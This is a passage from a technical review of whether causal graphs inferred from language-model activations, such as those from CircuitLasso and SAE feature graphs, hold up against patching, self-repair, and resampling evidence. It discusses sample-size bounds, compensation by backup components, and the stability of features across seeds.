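However, they calculated these changes within their own linear model, which predicts feature j as the sum of c_k W_kj over all features k. Setting c_i to zero changes that prediction by exactly c_i W_ij, so the effect of feature i is

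Δ_i = (sum of c_i over all questions) × (mean of W_ij over all j with W_ij > 0.01).

This calculation requires only the recorded activations and the fitted weights. It involves no intervention on GPT-2, and the score would be just as high if every arrow in the graph were false.

Much of the score probably comes from random features that have no outgoing arrows. Their effect is zero, which the formula replaces with 0.001 to avoid dividing by zero. The formula also caps each ratio at 10, so a comparison with such a feature usually counts as 10. If half of the random features had no outgoing arrows, these comparisons would contribute 5 points to the average.

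Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that many ratios reached the cap for this reason, and conclude that 5.65 is a lower bound. They suggest using only random features that have outgoing arrows, but this would probably lower the score by removing many of the capped ratios. The score may mainly measure how unevenly the arrows are spread among the features. This would explain why a random graph, which spreads its arrows more evenly, scored close to chance.

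The random baseline is also puzzling because it is 1.032 for all three benchmarks, although their graphs differ. The paper describes it as close to 1 "by construction", but if 30% of features had no outgoing arrows, comparing random features with each other would give an average of roughly 2.6 or more.

Of the other two baselines, one selects features by variance and scored 3.38, and the other selects them by average activation and scored 2.48. Neither uses the arrows, so both can select features that have none. Meherab and colleagues call the variance baseline "ROME-style", after a method that traces facts by intervening on a model, but say their version only ranks features by variance.

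They also acknowledge that their model is linear and that they used only one layer of one language model, and they recommend treating the graphs as partial evidence. They used the same 300 questions per benchmark for fitting and evaluation. They attribute the high score on LogiQA, a benchmark of logic questions, to its cleaner deductive structure. But their histogram shows LogiQA prompts with almost no words, because the benchmark stores its passages separately. If GPT-2 didn't receive those passages, the graph can't reflect any deduction from them.

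### Relations between tokens

Arrows within a layer can make sense if the nodes are hidden concepts that generated the text, instead of steps in the model's computation. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* takes this approach. It models the concepts z_t at token t as

z_t = Σ_τ B_τ z_(t−τ) + M z_t + ε_t,

where B_τ contains the influences from τ tokens earlier, M contains those within the same token, and ε_t is independent noise. The activations are a linear function of z_t. The researchers fitted the model to activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model, on 50 million tokens of text, with influences reaching back up to 20 tokens.

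The paper proves that the data determine the concepts and the graph if the concepts have a smooth density that is positive everywhere, earlier concepts affect later ones in sufficiently varied ways, the connections are sparse, and no two directly connected concepts have identical causes at earlier tokens. The theorem also assumes that a linear map can recover the concepts from the activations. No such map exists in general for the main examples, which have 3,072 features but only 768 activation dimensions.

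The method did well on simulated data. On real text, the researchers tested whether it could find known patterns, such as "APPEALS" at the start of legal documents and "AFFIRMED" at the end. They calculated a score by dividing the coefficient of the strongest relevant relation by the standard deviation of all coefficients. The method scored 19.95 on legal text, compared with 0.54 for a regression on ordinary SAE features. The scores were 8.63 and 0.94 for XML, and 2.66 and 0.74 for emails.

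These tests show that the method can find regularities in text, but not that Pythia uses its representation of "appeals" to compute anything about "affirmed". The model was reading existing documents, so the feature for "affirmed" could be active just because that word was in the input. A model that processed every word separately could show the same relation. To distinguish these cases, an experimenter would have to change the activation at "appeals" and check whether later activations change. The researchers tested their concepts by steering, which adds a concept's direction to the activations, but didn't test the relations this way.

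### CircuitLasso on GPT-2 small

The graph Yin and colleagues inferred from GPT-2 small connects features in successive layers, so its arrows could represent real influences. They used 8,551 sentences from CoLA, a collection of example sentences from linguistics publications, with each sentence labelled as acceptable or not. CircuitLasso predicted each layer's 32,768 SAE features, averaged over tokens, from the previous layer's averages.

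The last set of arrows, from layer 12 to the acceptability labels, comes from a classifier that Yin and colleagues trained on GPT-2's features. It predicts the labels poorly, with an accuracy of 95.7% on the training sentences but only 72.8% on new ones. With a penalty strong enough to shrink almost all its coefficients to zero, the classifier still reached 69.1%, so the features add less than four percentage points.

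The published diagram starts from four features in layer 12, which represent words ending in "-self", hunger or thirst, tiredness, and final punctuation. Only the "-self" feature is among the five with the largest coefficients in the classifier. Yin and colleagues traced the strongest arrows back from these four features to earlier layers. They say they chose the features and their parents to be easy to interpret, so the diagram is not a representative sample of the arrows, and its readability is weak evidence of how many are correct.

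The most plausible arrows connect features with the same meaning. The diagram contains a "-self" feature in each layer from 8 to 12, as one would expect if the residual stream carries this information forward. But even these arrows don't show how much a later feature depends on the earlier one, because later layers can also compute the same information from other parts of the stream.

#### Spurious and anti-causal arrows

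Yin and colleagues themselves call one of the arrows spurious, the one from a hunger feature in layer 11 to the "-self" feature in layer 12. They attribute it to sentences that contain both kinds of word, such as "He said that himself was hungry." In GPT-2, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a hunger feature at "hungry" can't affect a "-self" feature at "himself". But averaging over tokens removes their order, so the regression can't rule out this influence.

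Rare features make such coincidences more likely. Suppose one feature is active in 50 of the 8,551 sentences and another in 10. If just two sentences activate both, the features' correlation is about 0.09. That exceeds the penalty of about 0.05 that would typically be enough to exclude chance correlations among 32,768 candidates if the data were normally distributed. About one pair in 700 with these frequencies would share at least two sentences by chance. If all the candidates were as rare as the first feature, nearly 50 of them would therefore share at least two sentences with the second.

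Yin and colleagues say that another arrow, from a feature for eating in layer 8 to one for hunger in layer 9, appears "anti-causal" because people usually get hungry before they eat. They contrast it with an arrow from hunger in layer 9 to eating in layer 10, which they describe as capturing a causal relation. But cause and effect in a network need not match cause and effect in the world. A model can easily infer hunger from a mention of food, so the first arrow could be correct and the second false. Knowing the usual order of hunger and eating isn't enough to tell whether either arrow is correct.

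#### Ablating features and arrows

Yin and colleagues also tested the graph by ablation. In one test, they removed features from GPT-2 itself and measured how well the circuit alone preserved the classifier's output, and how much of that output remained without the circuit. The results were similar to those of SHIFT, a method that selects features by intervention. This is evidence that the selected features matter, although the researchers ran the test on the training sentences. But it doesn't test the arrows, because another graph with the same features would produce the same results.

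The second test removed arrows by setting their coefficients to zero in the linear model. A few arrows accounted for most of the predictions. Like the Causal Fidelity Score, this test shows which coefficients the fitted model relies on, but GPT-2 might not use the corresponding connections.

#### Removing a gender signal

Yin and colleagues then applied CircuitLasso to Bias-in-Bios, a dataset of professional biographies, where the task is to predict a person's profession. In the training data, all professors are men and all nurses are women, so a classifier can learn to rely on gender. The test data contain equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

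The researchers averaged the SAE features of one layer over each biography and trained a sparse linear classifier on them. They examined the features with large coefficients, identified by hand those related to gender, and set them to zero. They then used either the original classifier or one retrained without those features. The table gives the percentage of professions predicted correctly on the balanced test data.

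| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with all features | 61.9 | 69.6 | 70.8 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 72.8 | 77.1 |
| CircuitLasso | 90.5 | 77.5 | 81.5 |
| Linear probing | 84.0 | 90.5 | 95.0 |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1 | 94.2 | 96.0 |
| CircuitLasso, retrained | 94.2 | 95.1 | 96.9 |

CircuitLasso was slightly more accurate than SHIFT and much faster. Not counting the manual work, it took 107 seconds on the largest model, while SHIFT took 908. The retrained classifier also raised accuracy for the lowest-scoring group, from 4.1% with all features to 92.9% on Gemma-2-2B.

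This result is useful, but it provides no evidence about arrows between features, because the experiment used only one layer and inferred no such arrows. Yin and colleagues say that the experiment isn't a test of learning circuits across layers. The only arrows lead from features to the predicted profession. These arrows are the classifier's coefficients, and they are correct by definition because the classifier's prediction is a weighted sum of the features. The researchers changed only the classifier's inputs and left the language model untouched, so removing gender features would have worked equally well even if the graph of the model's earlier layers had been completely wrong.

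### Modules and hubs

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) did intervene on the language model, Gemma 2 2B. They gave it prompts such as three example sentences about capitals followed by "The capital city of China is". In each layer, they selected every feature that was among the five most active at any token. They connected two features in adjacent layers if their activations correlated above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens, and then removed features that were active in many unrelated contexts. They called the remaining connected groups modules.

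Correlations within a single prompt are weak evidence that one feature influences another. If two features are active only at the word "China", their correlation is exactly 1, however strongly each one activates. An arrow between them may therefore mean only that both respond to the same word.

The modules passed a demanding test. Deng and colleagues suppressed the module for one country, word or relation and amplified another, using prompts in a different format from those used to find the modules. For example, suppressing the China module and amplifying the Nigeria module could make the model answer "English", Nigeria's official language, when asked for China's language. The table shows how often the output changed to the intended answer.

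| Task | Change the country or word | Change the relation | Change both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

For facts about countries, using only the most influential feature of each module gave success rates of 83%, 83% and 75%. A module therefore contains more of the relevant information than any one of its features. This doesn't show that the arrows within the module are right, since suppressing the same features would have the same effect if they were connected differently. Deng and colleagues could have tested an arrow directly by suppressing only the earlier feature and measuring the later one.

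The modules were chosen by hand, some after tests had shown how suppressing them changed the output. The tasks covered only 10 countries, 11 English words and 8 verbs. Some modules didn't represent what they were meant to. Amplifying the one for "sink" produced "sought" and "slid", so it may represent words beginning with s.

*Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly tests the nodes of a graph based on correlated activity. In five Qwen2.5 models, disabling the 1% of neurons in a middle layer with the most connections reduced accuracy by 45–70%, compared with less than 1% for random neurons. *Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for models that process images and text, and also intervenes on pairs of neurons joined by strong edges. Intervening on pairs comes closer to testing the edges, but a drop in task performance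 can show that a pair is important without showing that either neuron influences the other.

### When associations mispredict effects

Recorded activations can be unreliable for finding important nodes, despite the success of these modules and hubs. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested this for individual SAE features and found large errors. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a score based on recorded data ranked first hardly changed this probability, while removing the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

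Guo and colleagues use a simple example to show that regression can suggest a causal effect that doesn't exist. Suppose two coordinates of an activation vector always have the same value, but the output depends only on the second. Regressing the output on the first gives a coefficient of 1, even though changing the first alone has no effect.

They also prove a more general result. Let x be an activation vector and F(x) the output, and suppose no recorded activations differ along some direction ζ. Then

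F(x) + ζᵀ(x − x₁),

where x₁ is one of the recorded vectors, gives the same output as F on all the recorded data. But it responds differently to an intervention along ζ. Unless one restricts which functions F could be, recorded data can't determine the size or even the sign of that intervention's effect. In their experiments, each group of similar prompts had at most 11 members, so its activations differed along at most ten directions. Nearly all of a typical steering intervention lay outside these directions. More varied prompts would cover more directions, but only those that occur naturally.

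The experiments covered GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, on tasks such as factual recall and arithmetic. Large regression coefficients typically overstated the real effect of a small intervention on the feature by a factor of about 130 to 400. Guo and colleagues regressed the output on one feature at a time, so each coefficient also includes the influence of everything that varies with that feature. Regressing on many features at once, as CircuitLasso does, removes some of this error.

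When Guo and colleagues removed single features completely, the regression predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 17–35% of cases. These figures are below 50% partly because they counted a prediction of no effect as wrong. The regression used only the last token, so it predicted no effect for features that were active only at earlier tokens. Predictions from the model's gradients, which require access to its computation, were correct in 91–97% of cases.

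Guo and colleagues also mention a 2025 method by Enkhbayar that limits false discoveries when selecting SAE features. It adapts "knockoffs", a statistical technique for finding variables that are still associated with an outcome after accounting for all the others. Guo and colleagues note that limiting selection errors in this way does not test the effects of interventions.

### Concepts that the model labels itself

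Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, build graphs whose nodes are concepts that a language model identifies in a text when asked. They don't record activations. For a description of a patient, for example, the model might label "headache" as present and as evidence for migraine or sinusitis. They studied three models on medical diagnosis, film review sentiment, and judging which of two answers is better.

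They generated much of the data by having the model rewrite texts:

1. Choose a concept and a class, such as sensitivity to light and migraine.
2. Ask the model to strengthen or weaken the link between them while keeping the other concepts the same.
3. Ask the model to label the concepts in the new text.
4. Keep the text if the chosen concept changed as intended and no more than one or two others changed.
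5. Repeat the process with the new text and other concepts.

A causal discovery algorithm called σ-CG, which allows cycles, then inferred a graph from the labelled texts. The rewritten texts include combinations of concepts that are rare in the originals, which addresses a weakness of observational data.

But the labels have the same problem as features from a single layer. The model classifies a text in response to one prompt and labels its concepts in response to another, so the labels are not inputs to the classification, and the text is a common cause of both. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues assume that the text affects the classification only through the concepts, and they build this assumption into their graphs.

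The researchers checked the graphs by predicting each node from its parents. For the final classification, predictions from the parents were 2–8 percentage points more accurate than the average for alternative sets of nodes, meaning all sets that left out at least one parent. This shows that the algorithm selected informative concepts, but not that the arrows between them point the right way, because an effect can predict its cause too. The researchers acknowledge that their check covers only direct parents, not longer causal chains, and that the model's labels and its judgements of its own rewrites may be wrong.

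Step 4 could also hide real influences. If increasing one concept really did change three others, the procedure would reject every rewrite in which this happened and keep only those where most of the effect was absent. The algorithm receives all the texts as one dataset and does not use the record of which concept each rewrite was meant to change. That record could provide more direct evidence, because comparing the labels before and after each rewrite would show which other concepts tend to change with the chosen one.

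## What interventions on the network can establish

Most researchers who inferred arrows from a language model's activations never changed the earlier component to see whether the later one responded. That experiment is easy to run, and the 2003 theorem doesn't apply to it. But it has limits, mainly because trained networks respond to interventions in ways that don't appear in normal runs.

### Patching as an experiment

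In a normal run, a component's activation depends on the components before it. Activation patching overrides that activation, which removes every arrow into the component from the causal graph but keeps the arrows out of it. A hidden common cause can then no longer create an association between the component and the output. For this reason, randomised experiments allow uniformly consistent tests, as Robins and colleagues remark.

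Patching lets an experimenter measure the exact effect of an intervention on a single prompt, because a network computes the same activations every time it processes that prompt and can be run both with and without the patch. This is an advantage over a medical trial, which has to compare different patients because each one either takes the drug or doesn't. The only statistical uncertainty is about the patch's effect on prompts that weren't tested.

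The experimenter must also decide whether to let the other components respond to a patch or hold them at their recorded values. In the earlier example of two heads that nearly cancel, patching head A measures its total effect of 0.05 if head B can respond, and its direct effect of 1 if B is held fixed. In a graph that includes B, an arrow from A to the output represents the direct effect.

### How many prompts are enough

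Suppose the outcome is the probability that the model assigns to the right answer, so a patch's effect on any prompt is between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded quantities, limits the probability that the average over n independently drawn prompts is off by ε or more:

P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−nε²/2).

For one edge, n = 2 ln(40)/0.05², or about 2,950 prompts, is enough to keep the error within 0.05 with 95% confidence. To cover k edges at once, the researcher divides the 5% chance of a larger error equally among them, which gives n = 2 ln(40k)/0.05². For 10,000 edges, about 10,300 prompts are enough. These figures hold for any distribution over prompts and any correlation between components. The 2003 theorem rules out this kind of advance guarantee for observational data.

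| Effects to estimate | Prompts | Patched runs |
|---|---|---|
| One edge | 2,950 | 2,950 |
| 10,000 edges | 10,300 | 103 million |
| All edges between two layers of 32,768 features | 19,600 | 21 trillion |
| Removing each possible group of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads | 82,800 | about 10⁴⁸ |

The number of prompts needed grows very slowly, but each effect must be measured in a separate run on every prompt. Interventions are therefore limited by the number of experiments rather than the amount of data.

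The guarantee covers the average effect of one particular patch on one outcome, for the distribution that the prompts came from. If all the prompts follow one template, it doesn't cover other text. An average of zero can also result from an effect of 0.5 on half the prompts and −0.5 on the rest. An error of 0.05 is too large to distinguish an arrow with a smaller effect from no arrow, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the whole graph. Many studies measure differences between logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. These differences have no fixed bounds, so a similar guarantee would need an assumption about how widely they vary.

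### Compensation for a missing component

A patch can have a small effect because the component does little, or because other components compensate for its absence. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might otherwise have explained the redundancy. They also found that late MLP layers lower the score of the most likely next token.

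*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) attributes part of this self-repair to the network's rescaling of the residual stream and part to neurons that normally erase some of a head's output. For example, if a head writes x and the neurons write −0.7x, the net contribution is 0.3x. Ablating the head also stops the erasure, so the output falls by 0.3x instead of x.

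These neurons are a counterweight because they oppose the head in every normal run. A backup, which does nothing until the head is missing, can produce the same result. The table compares the two for a first component that writes 1. The second component is either a counterweight that erases 70% of this or a backup that writes 0.7 when the first is missing.

| Intervention | Output with a counterweight | Output with a backup |
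|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 1 |
| Remove the first component | 0 | 0.7 |
| Remove the second component | 1 | 1 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 |

Removing the first component lowers the output by 0.3 in both cases, but the recorded data look different. With the counterweight, the output rises by only 0.3 when the first component's activation rises by 1, although the direct effect is 1. If the counterweight erased 99% of the direct effect instead of 70%, the output would rise by only 0.01. This near-violation of faithfulness might make the association too weak to detect.

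No effects cancel in the backup case, and the output follows the first component one for one as long as that component stays within its normal range. The backup's recorded activation is always zero, so the data contain no evidence of what would change it. Strictly speaking, faithfulness fails here too, because a constant is independent of everything. But more data of the same kind can't help, since the backup would appear in the data only if some prompts naturally switched the first component off.

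#### Counterweights in normal runs

Counterweights appear to be common. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), Patrawala, Feng and colleagues compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer's contribution tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show this pattern.

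A shared cause could have produced the opposition, so the researchers also intervened. They scaled one layer's contribution to values between zero and twice its normal size, and the next layer's opposition grew roughly in proportion to that contribution.

They then analysed how the next layer responds to small changes in each of the fifty directions where a layer's contribution was strongest, which together account for at least 15% of its variance. Many of these directions had a response close to −1, so the next layer removes almost exactly what the previous one added. Others had a response of about 0.5, so the next layer reinforces them. A component that writes mainly in the directions with a response near −1 would have almost no total effect on later layers through its own token position, except for whatever the next layer computed from it. This is close to the cancellation that causes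 errors in PC.

The pattern also helps answer the earlier question of whether training makes cancellation more or less common. OLMo 7B, which has public training checkpoints, had no consistent opposition 5% of the way through training. Opposition appeared by 21% and then strengthened. Training therefore produces cancellation between adjacent layers in these models, so one can't treat that cancellation as an unlikely coincidence.

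Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general comes from standing counterweights. They asked four models with seven to nine billion parameters whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that account for slightly more than half of the total effect on the answer. They then varied the signal from these neurons gradually. At a dose of λ = 1, a neuron has its normal value, and at λ = −1 it has its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer. The contribution E of a later component to the correct answer was approximately a straight line:

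E(λ) = own + γλ.

A straight line means the later component responds to every change in the signal, including natural ones, whereas a dormant backup's contribution would stay flat until the backup switched on. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those had negative slopes, so they act as counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at two doses in between fairly well.

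However, Ahmad and colleagues studied only one task, and they chose components whose output weights favour or suppress words related to truth, so the share of counterweights may not be typical. The cancellation was also far from complete. The largest of the four counterweights they feature, in Qwen2.5-7B, reduced the model's preference for the right answers by 5.7 logits, leaving 18.8.

#### Backups that appear only under ablation

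Other results suggest that dormant backups also exist. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both kinds of compensation in Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten retrieval heads one at a time, backup heads contributed more and more, and the heads that normally suppress the copied token gradually stopped suppressing it. Cutting only the direct connection from the retrieval heads to the backup heads did not trigger the backups. Their response must therefore depend on other paths, so a direct arrow between the two groups would describe it poorly.

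### Removing several components at once

The best-studied backups are in GPT-2 small's circuit for completing sentences with the right name. In a sentence where Mary and John go to a store and John gives someone a drink, the model should answer "Mary". In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated the three heads that mainly copy the right name. The model's preference for that name, originally 2.57 logits, changed by only 0.28. Ablating eight backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

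Extra damage alone doesn't show that a component is a backup. In both columns of the table above, removing the two components together lowers the output by 0.7 more than the sum of their separate effects. Gong and colleagues therefore measure how a component's own effect changes after the primary heads are removed. In the table, the effect of removing the second component grows from 0 to 0.7 if it is a backup and shrinks from 0.7 to 0 if it is a counterweight.

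Their method ranks all the other heads by this growth. It ranked a random backup head above a random non-backup head with probability 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that uses only the intact network. When they removed other groups of three heads, causing similar damage, the probability fell to 0.40. The result therefore depends on removing the primary heads, which the researcher has to know in advance.

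Gong and colleagues also prove that no score based on a component's activation, gradient and individual ablation effect in the intact network can always distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component. A graph inferred from normal runs can't always distinguish them either.

#### Two answers from one head

The measured effect of even a single patch depends on what the other components are doing. An experimenter can put a head's activation from an altered prompt into a normal run and measure how much performance is lost, or put its normal activation into a run on the altered prompt and measure how much is restored. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) compared the two measures for the name-completion circuit. One of the main heads that copy names ranked 12th of 144 by loss (0.29 logits) but first by restoration (2.58 logits).

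The gap between the two measures is an interaction effect, the extent to which the head's influence depends on the rest of the network. It is zero if the later computation is linear over the relevant range and tends to be small if the two prompts are nearly identical. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two measures ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically (a correlation of 0.996). For name completion in GPT-2 medium, the correlation was as low as 0.15.

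Neither ranking is sufficient. The loss measure underrates several backup heads. The restoration measure scores heads that detect the repeated name near zero, because the altered prompts contain no repeated name, which leaves these heads with nothing to pass on.

Ablating groups of heads gives results that no set of single patches would predict. Ablating all 144 heads lowered the preference for the right name by 3.68 logits, less than the 4.75 from ablating only the circuit's 26 heads. Ablating the heads outside the circuit lowers the preference by 1.44 logits when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit has already been ablated.

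These interactions are rare in some of the networks that researchers use as ground truth. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically none in 99 of 129 compiled programs from the InterpBench repository. CircuitLasso was tested on networks trained to imitate such programs, so its good results are probably weak evidence about how it handles compensation.

#### Searching for groups

Testing every group of heads is impossible, as the table of sample sizes shows, so current methods search for the informative groups. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) bases its approach on a standard puzzle about causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw seems to make no difference. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle,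 her throw does make a difference.

The equivalent in a network is to patch some components while pinning later ones to their normal values, so that the later ones can't compensate. Without pinning, the backup heads in the name-completion circuit appeared more important than the primary heads, with an effect of 0.74 for the backups and 0.14 for the primary heads. Averaging over different choices of which components to pin reversed the order, with 0.60 for the backups and 1.16 for the primary heads.

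The researchers then trained an algorithm, JuntaLearner, to find groups of heads with large joint effects. It starts with large groups, which can contain both a primary head and its backups, and gradually moves to smaller ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, it took 14–16 minutes on the slowest task, while patching every head individually took 97 minutes.

The improvement in accuracy is small so far. Across 15 combinations of models and tasks, on a measure of how much of the behaviour disappears when the selected heads are removed, the default version scored 0.65 and individual patching scored 0.64. Pinning every eligible component improved one measure in one of the three models and lowered all the scores in the other two. The main experiments covered only attention heads.

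### Activations that the network never produces

Hoeffding's inequality guarantees an accurate estimate of a patch's effect, even if the patch puts the network into a state that never occurs naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that patching individual coordinates will eventually produce such a state for almost any shape the natural activations might form.

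Suppose two activations always lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, and a later neuron fires only when their sum exceeds 1.5. Within the circle the sum never exceeds √2, about 1.41, so the neuron never fires in normal runs. But (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both possible, and a patch that takes the first activation from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. The neuron then fires, and an experimenter would draw an arrow that plays no part in the network's normal behaviour.

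Grant and colleagues also tested three popular kinds of intervention, including replacing activations with sparse autoencoder reconstructions, and found that all three moved activations away from their natural distribution. This is harmless when the change is in a direction that doesn't affect the next computation. In other cases the intervention activates a hidden pathway, and the output may match the researcher's hypothesis for the wrong reason. Which pathway an intervention uses matters for explaining a model's normal behaviour, but it may not matter for controlling the model.

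Setting an activation to zero can be a surprisingly large change. In the notation of Ahmad and colleagues, setting a neuron to the value v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ,

where m is the average of its values on the two matching statements and Δ is the second value minus the first. If a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 5 on its false counterpart, setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of 4. The experimenter meant to remove the signal, but has made it four times as strong. Replacing the activation with its average over a dataset usually gives smaller doses, but these also vary from prompt to prompt.

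### Different routes to the same behaviour

Interventions can distinguish networks that recorded activations cannot. *Latent Assembly* (Chen, Zhang and Feng, 2026) compared two kinds of small transformer that behave identically. Both compute an intermediate result and an exact copy of it, but one uses the original in its next step and the other uses the copy. The two values are always equal, so recorded activations can't show which one the network uses. Changing only the original had the intended effect in all 64 cases in the first kind of network and in none of 64 in the second.

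However, if a network used either of two values whenever the other was missing, changing one at a time would have no effect. If it used both, a researcher could find two different circuits that each reproduce the behaviour. A successful patch therefore shows that a circuit can produce the behaviour, but not that it is the only one that can.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that many problems in interpretability come from making claims that are stronger than the evidence. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder" of causation, which separates questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals. Their main example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

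- *Association.* If certain activations predict refusal, a researcher can conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer. It doesn't follow that the layer computes it, since an earlier layer could influence both.
- *Intervention.* If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can conclude that this intervention affects refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't follow that this is the only refusal mechanism, or that it will work against new jailbreaks, meaning prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.
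- *Counterfactual.* For one prompt that did jailbreak the model, the researcher asks which change in the activations would have caused a refusal. The answer applies to that run and doesn't automatically generalise to other prompts.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence for them. They judged a claim's strength partly by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers may use loosely, so the figure is a rough estimate.

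A researcher can check some of the simplest counterfactual claims by running the network again, if the claim specifies the prompt, the new activation and what to hold fixed. The view that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable therefore seems too pessimistic for these cases. Claims about a concept such as "honesty" are much harder to verify, because the same change in activations may alter several concepts at once.

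By this standard, "A drives B" means that intervening on A would change B. Recorded activations are evidence only that A and B are associated, and assumptions such as faithfulness are meant to justify inferring the causal claim from that association. Patching A tests the claim directly, but only for the values and prompts in the experiment.

### Using recorded activations to choose the experiments

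The two kinds of evidence can complement each other, because observational methods take little compute and interventions are reliable. Chen and colleagues combined them in a study of how language models look up entries in a table. They first searched for structure in recorded activations alone. With their labels removed, eight internal states fitted one of 840 arrangements much better than the others. That arrangement matched which record and which field each prompt asked for.

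The researchers then tested this by taking an activation from a prompt about Alice's job and putting it into a prompt that had a different table and asked for Bob's city. Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-4-12B always answered with Alice's city from the new table, and Llama-3.1-8B did so 83% of the time. The activation therefore specifies which record to read and doesn't contain the answer. The researchers had set the two-by-four shape of the arrangement in advance, so the search relied on some prior information.

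A similar procedure for a graph of features could work as follows:

1. Fit a regression to recorded activations, using the layer order and a weak penalty. A false arrow costs only some extra runs, but the next two steps can't recover an arrow that this one misses.
2. Draw new prompts and test each proposed arrow on them. Change only what the later component receives from the earlier one, hold its other inputs fixed, and measure its response. Reusing the old prompts would invalidate the guarantee, because some arrows will have looked strong on them by chance.
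3. Use activations from real prompts, at several strengths, and check that the results don't depend on extreme values.
4. Remove the important components together, then look for others whose effects have grown.

If the regression yields 1,000 candidate arrows and the responses are scaled so that effects lie between −1 and 1, the second step needs about 8,500 prompts and 8.5 million patched runs. Testing every possible arrow between two large layers would take 21 trillion patched runs.

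The procedure would remove many false arrows, but it would still miss real ones that the regression doesn't pick out as candidates, such as those from heads whose effects nearly cancel. The weights may help find these arrows. Ahmad and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 between the strength of a counterweight or relay (a component that reinforces the signal) and how well its input weights line up with the earlier neuron's output weights. A researcher could add pairs with well-aligned weights to the candidates even if their recorded activations show no association.

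A researcher could estimate how many real edges are missing from the graph by testing a random sample of the rejected edges. If none of 3,000 sampled edges had a real effect, the researcher could be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of all rejected edges do. If a billion edges were rejected, up to a million real ones could still be missing.

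## What resampling and internal checks can show

A researcher who can't test every arrow by patching may instead repeat the analysis with a new random seed, new prompts from the same source, or a different kind of prompt, and check whether the same graph comes out. A graph can be stable under one of these changes but not the others, and it can be wrong even if it is stable under all of them.

### New random seeds

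SAE training starts from random weights, so a new seed can change a graph's nodes before anyone infers the arrows between them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B. Autoencoders trained with different seeds shared only 30% of their features.

The share of features that recur across training runs depends heavily on the settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia-70M, using three seeds per setting. They called a feature stable if both other runs contained one pointing in nearly the same direction. With 64 features active at a time, 64% were stable, but with 256 active, only 3% were. An arrow between two features can recur only if both features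 do. If features recur independently, at most 41% of arrows can recur when 64% of features do, and at most 9% when 30% of features do.

An unstable feature isn't necessarily noise. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that unstable features concentrate in low-dimensional subspaces that different runs do reproduce. Two runs can then give different graphs that both describe the same computation correctly. Suppose one run finds features s and t, and a later component equals s. The graph has one arrow, from s. Another run might describe the same plane by s + t and s − t. The later component is half the sum of these, so the new graph has two arrows, one from each.

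Longer training makes features more stable. Among the features that Lim and colleagues could classify as stable or unstable, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. Meherab and colleagues trained their autoencoders on only 300 questions per benchmark, so there is reason to doubt that another seed would give the same 64 features. Their claim that the graphs are "stable across seeds" is based on the small spread of the Causal Fidelity Score over five seeds. They don't report how much the graphs' arrows overlap between seeds, and graphs with very different arrows could produce similar scores.

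### A false arrow in every resample

The bootstrap is the usual way to imitate collecting new prompts from the same source. The researcher draws n prompts with replacement from the n recorded ones, infers a graph from this sample, and repeats the process perhaps a hundred times. An arrow's edge frequency is the share of these graphs that contain it.

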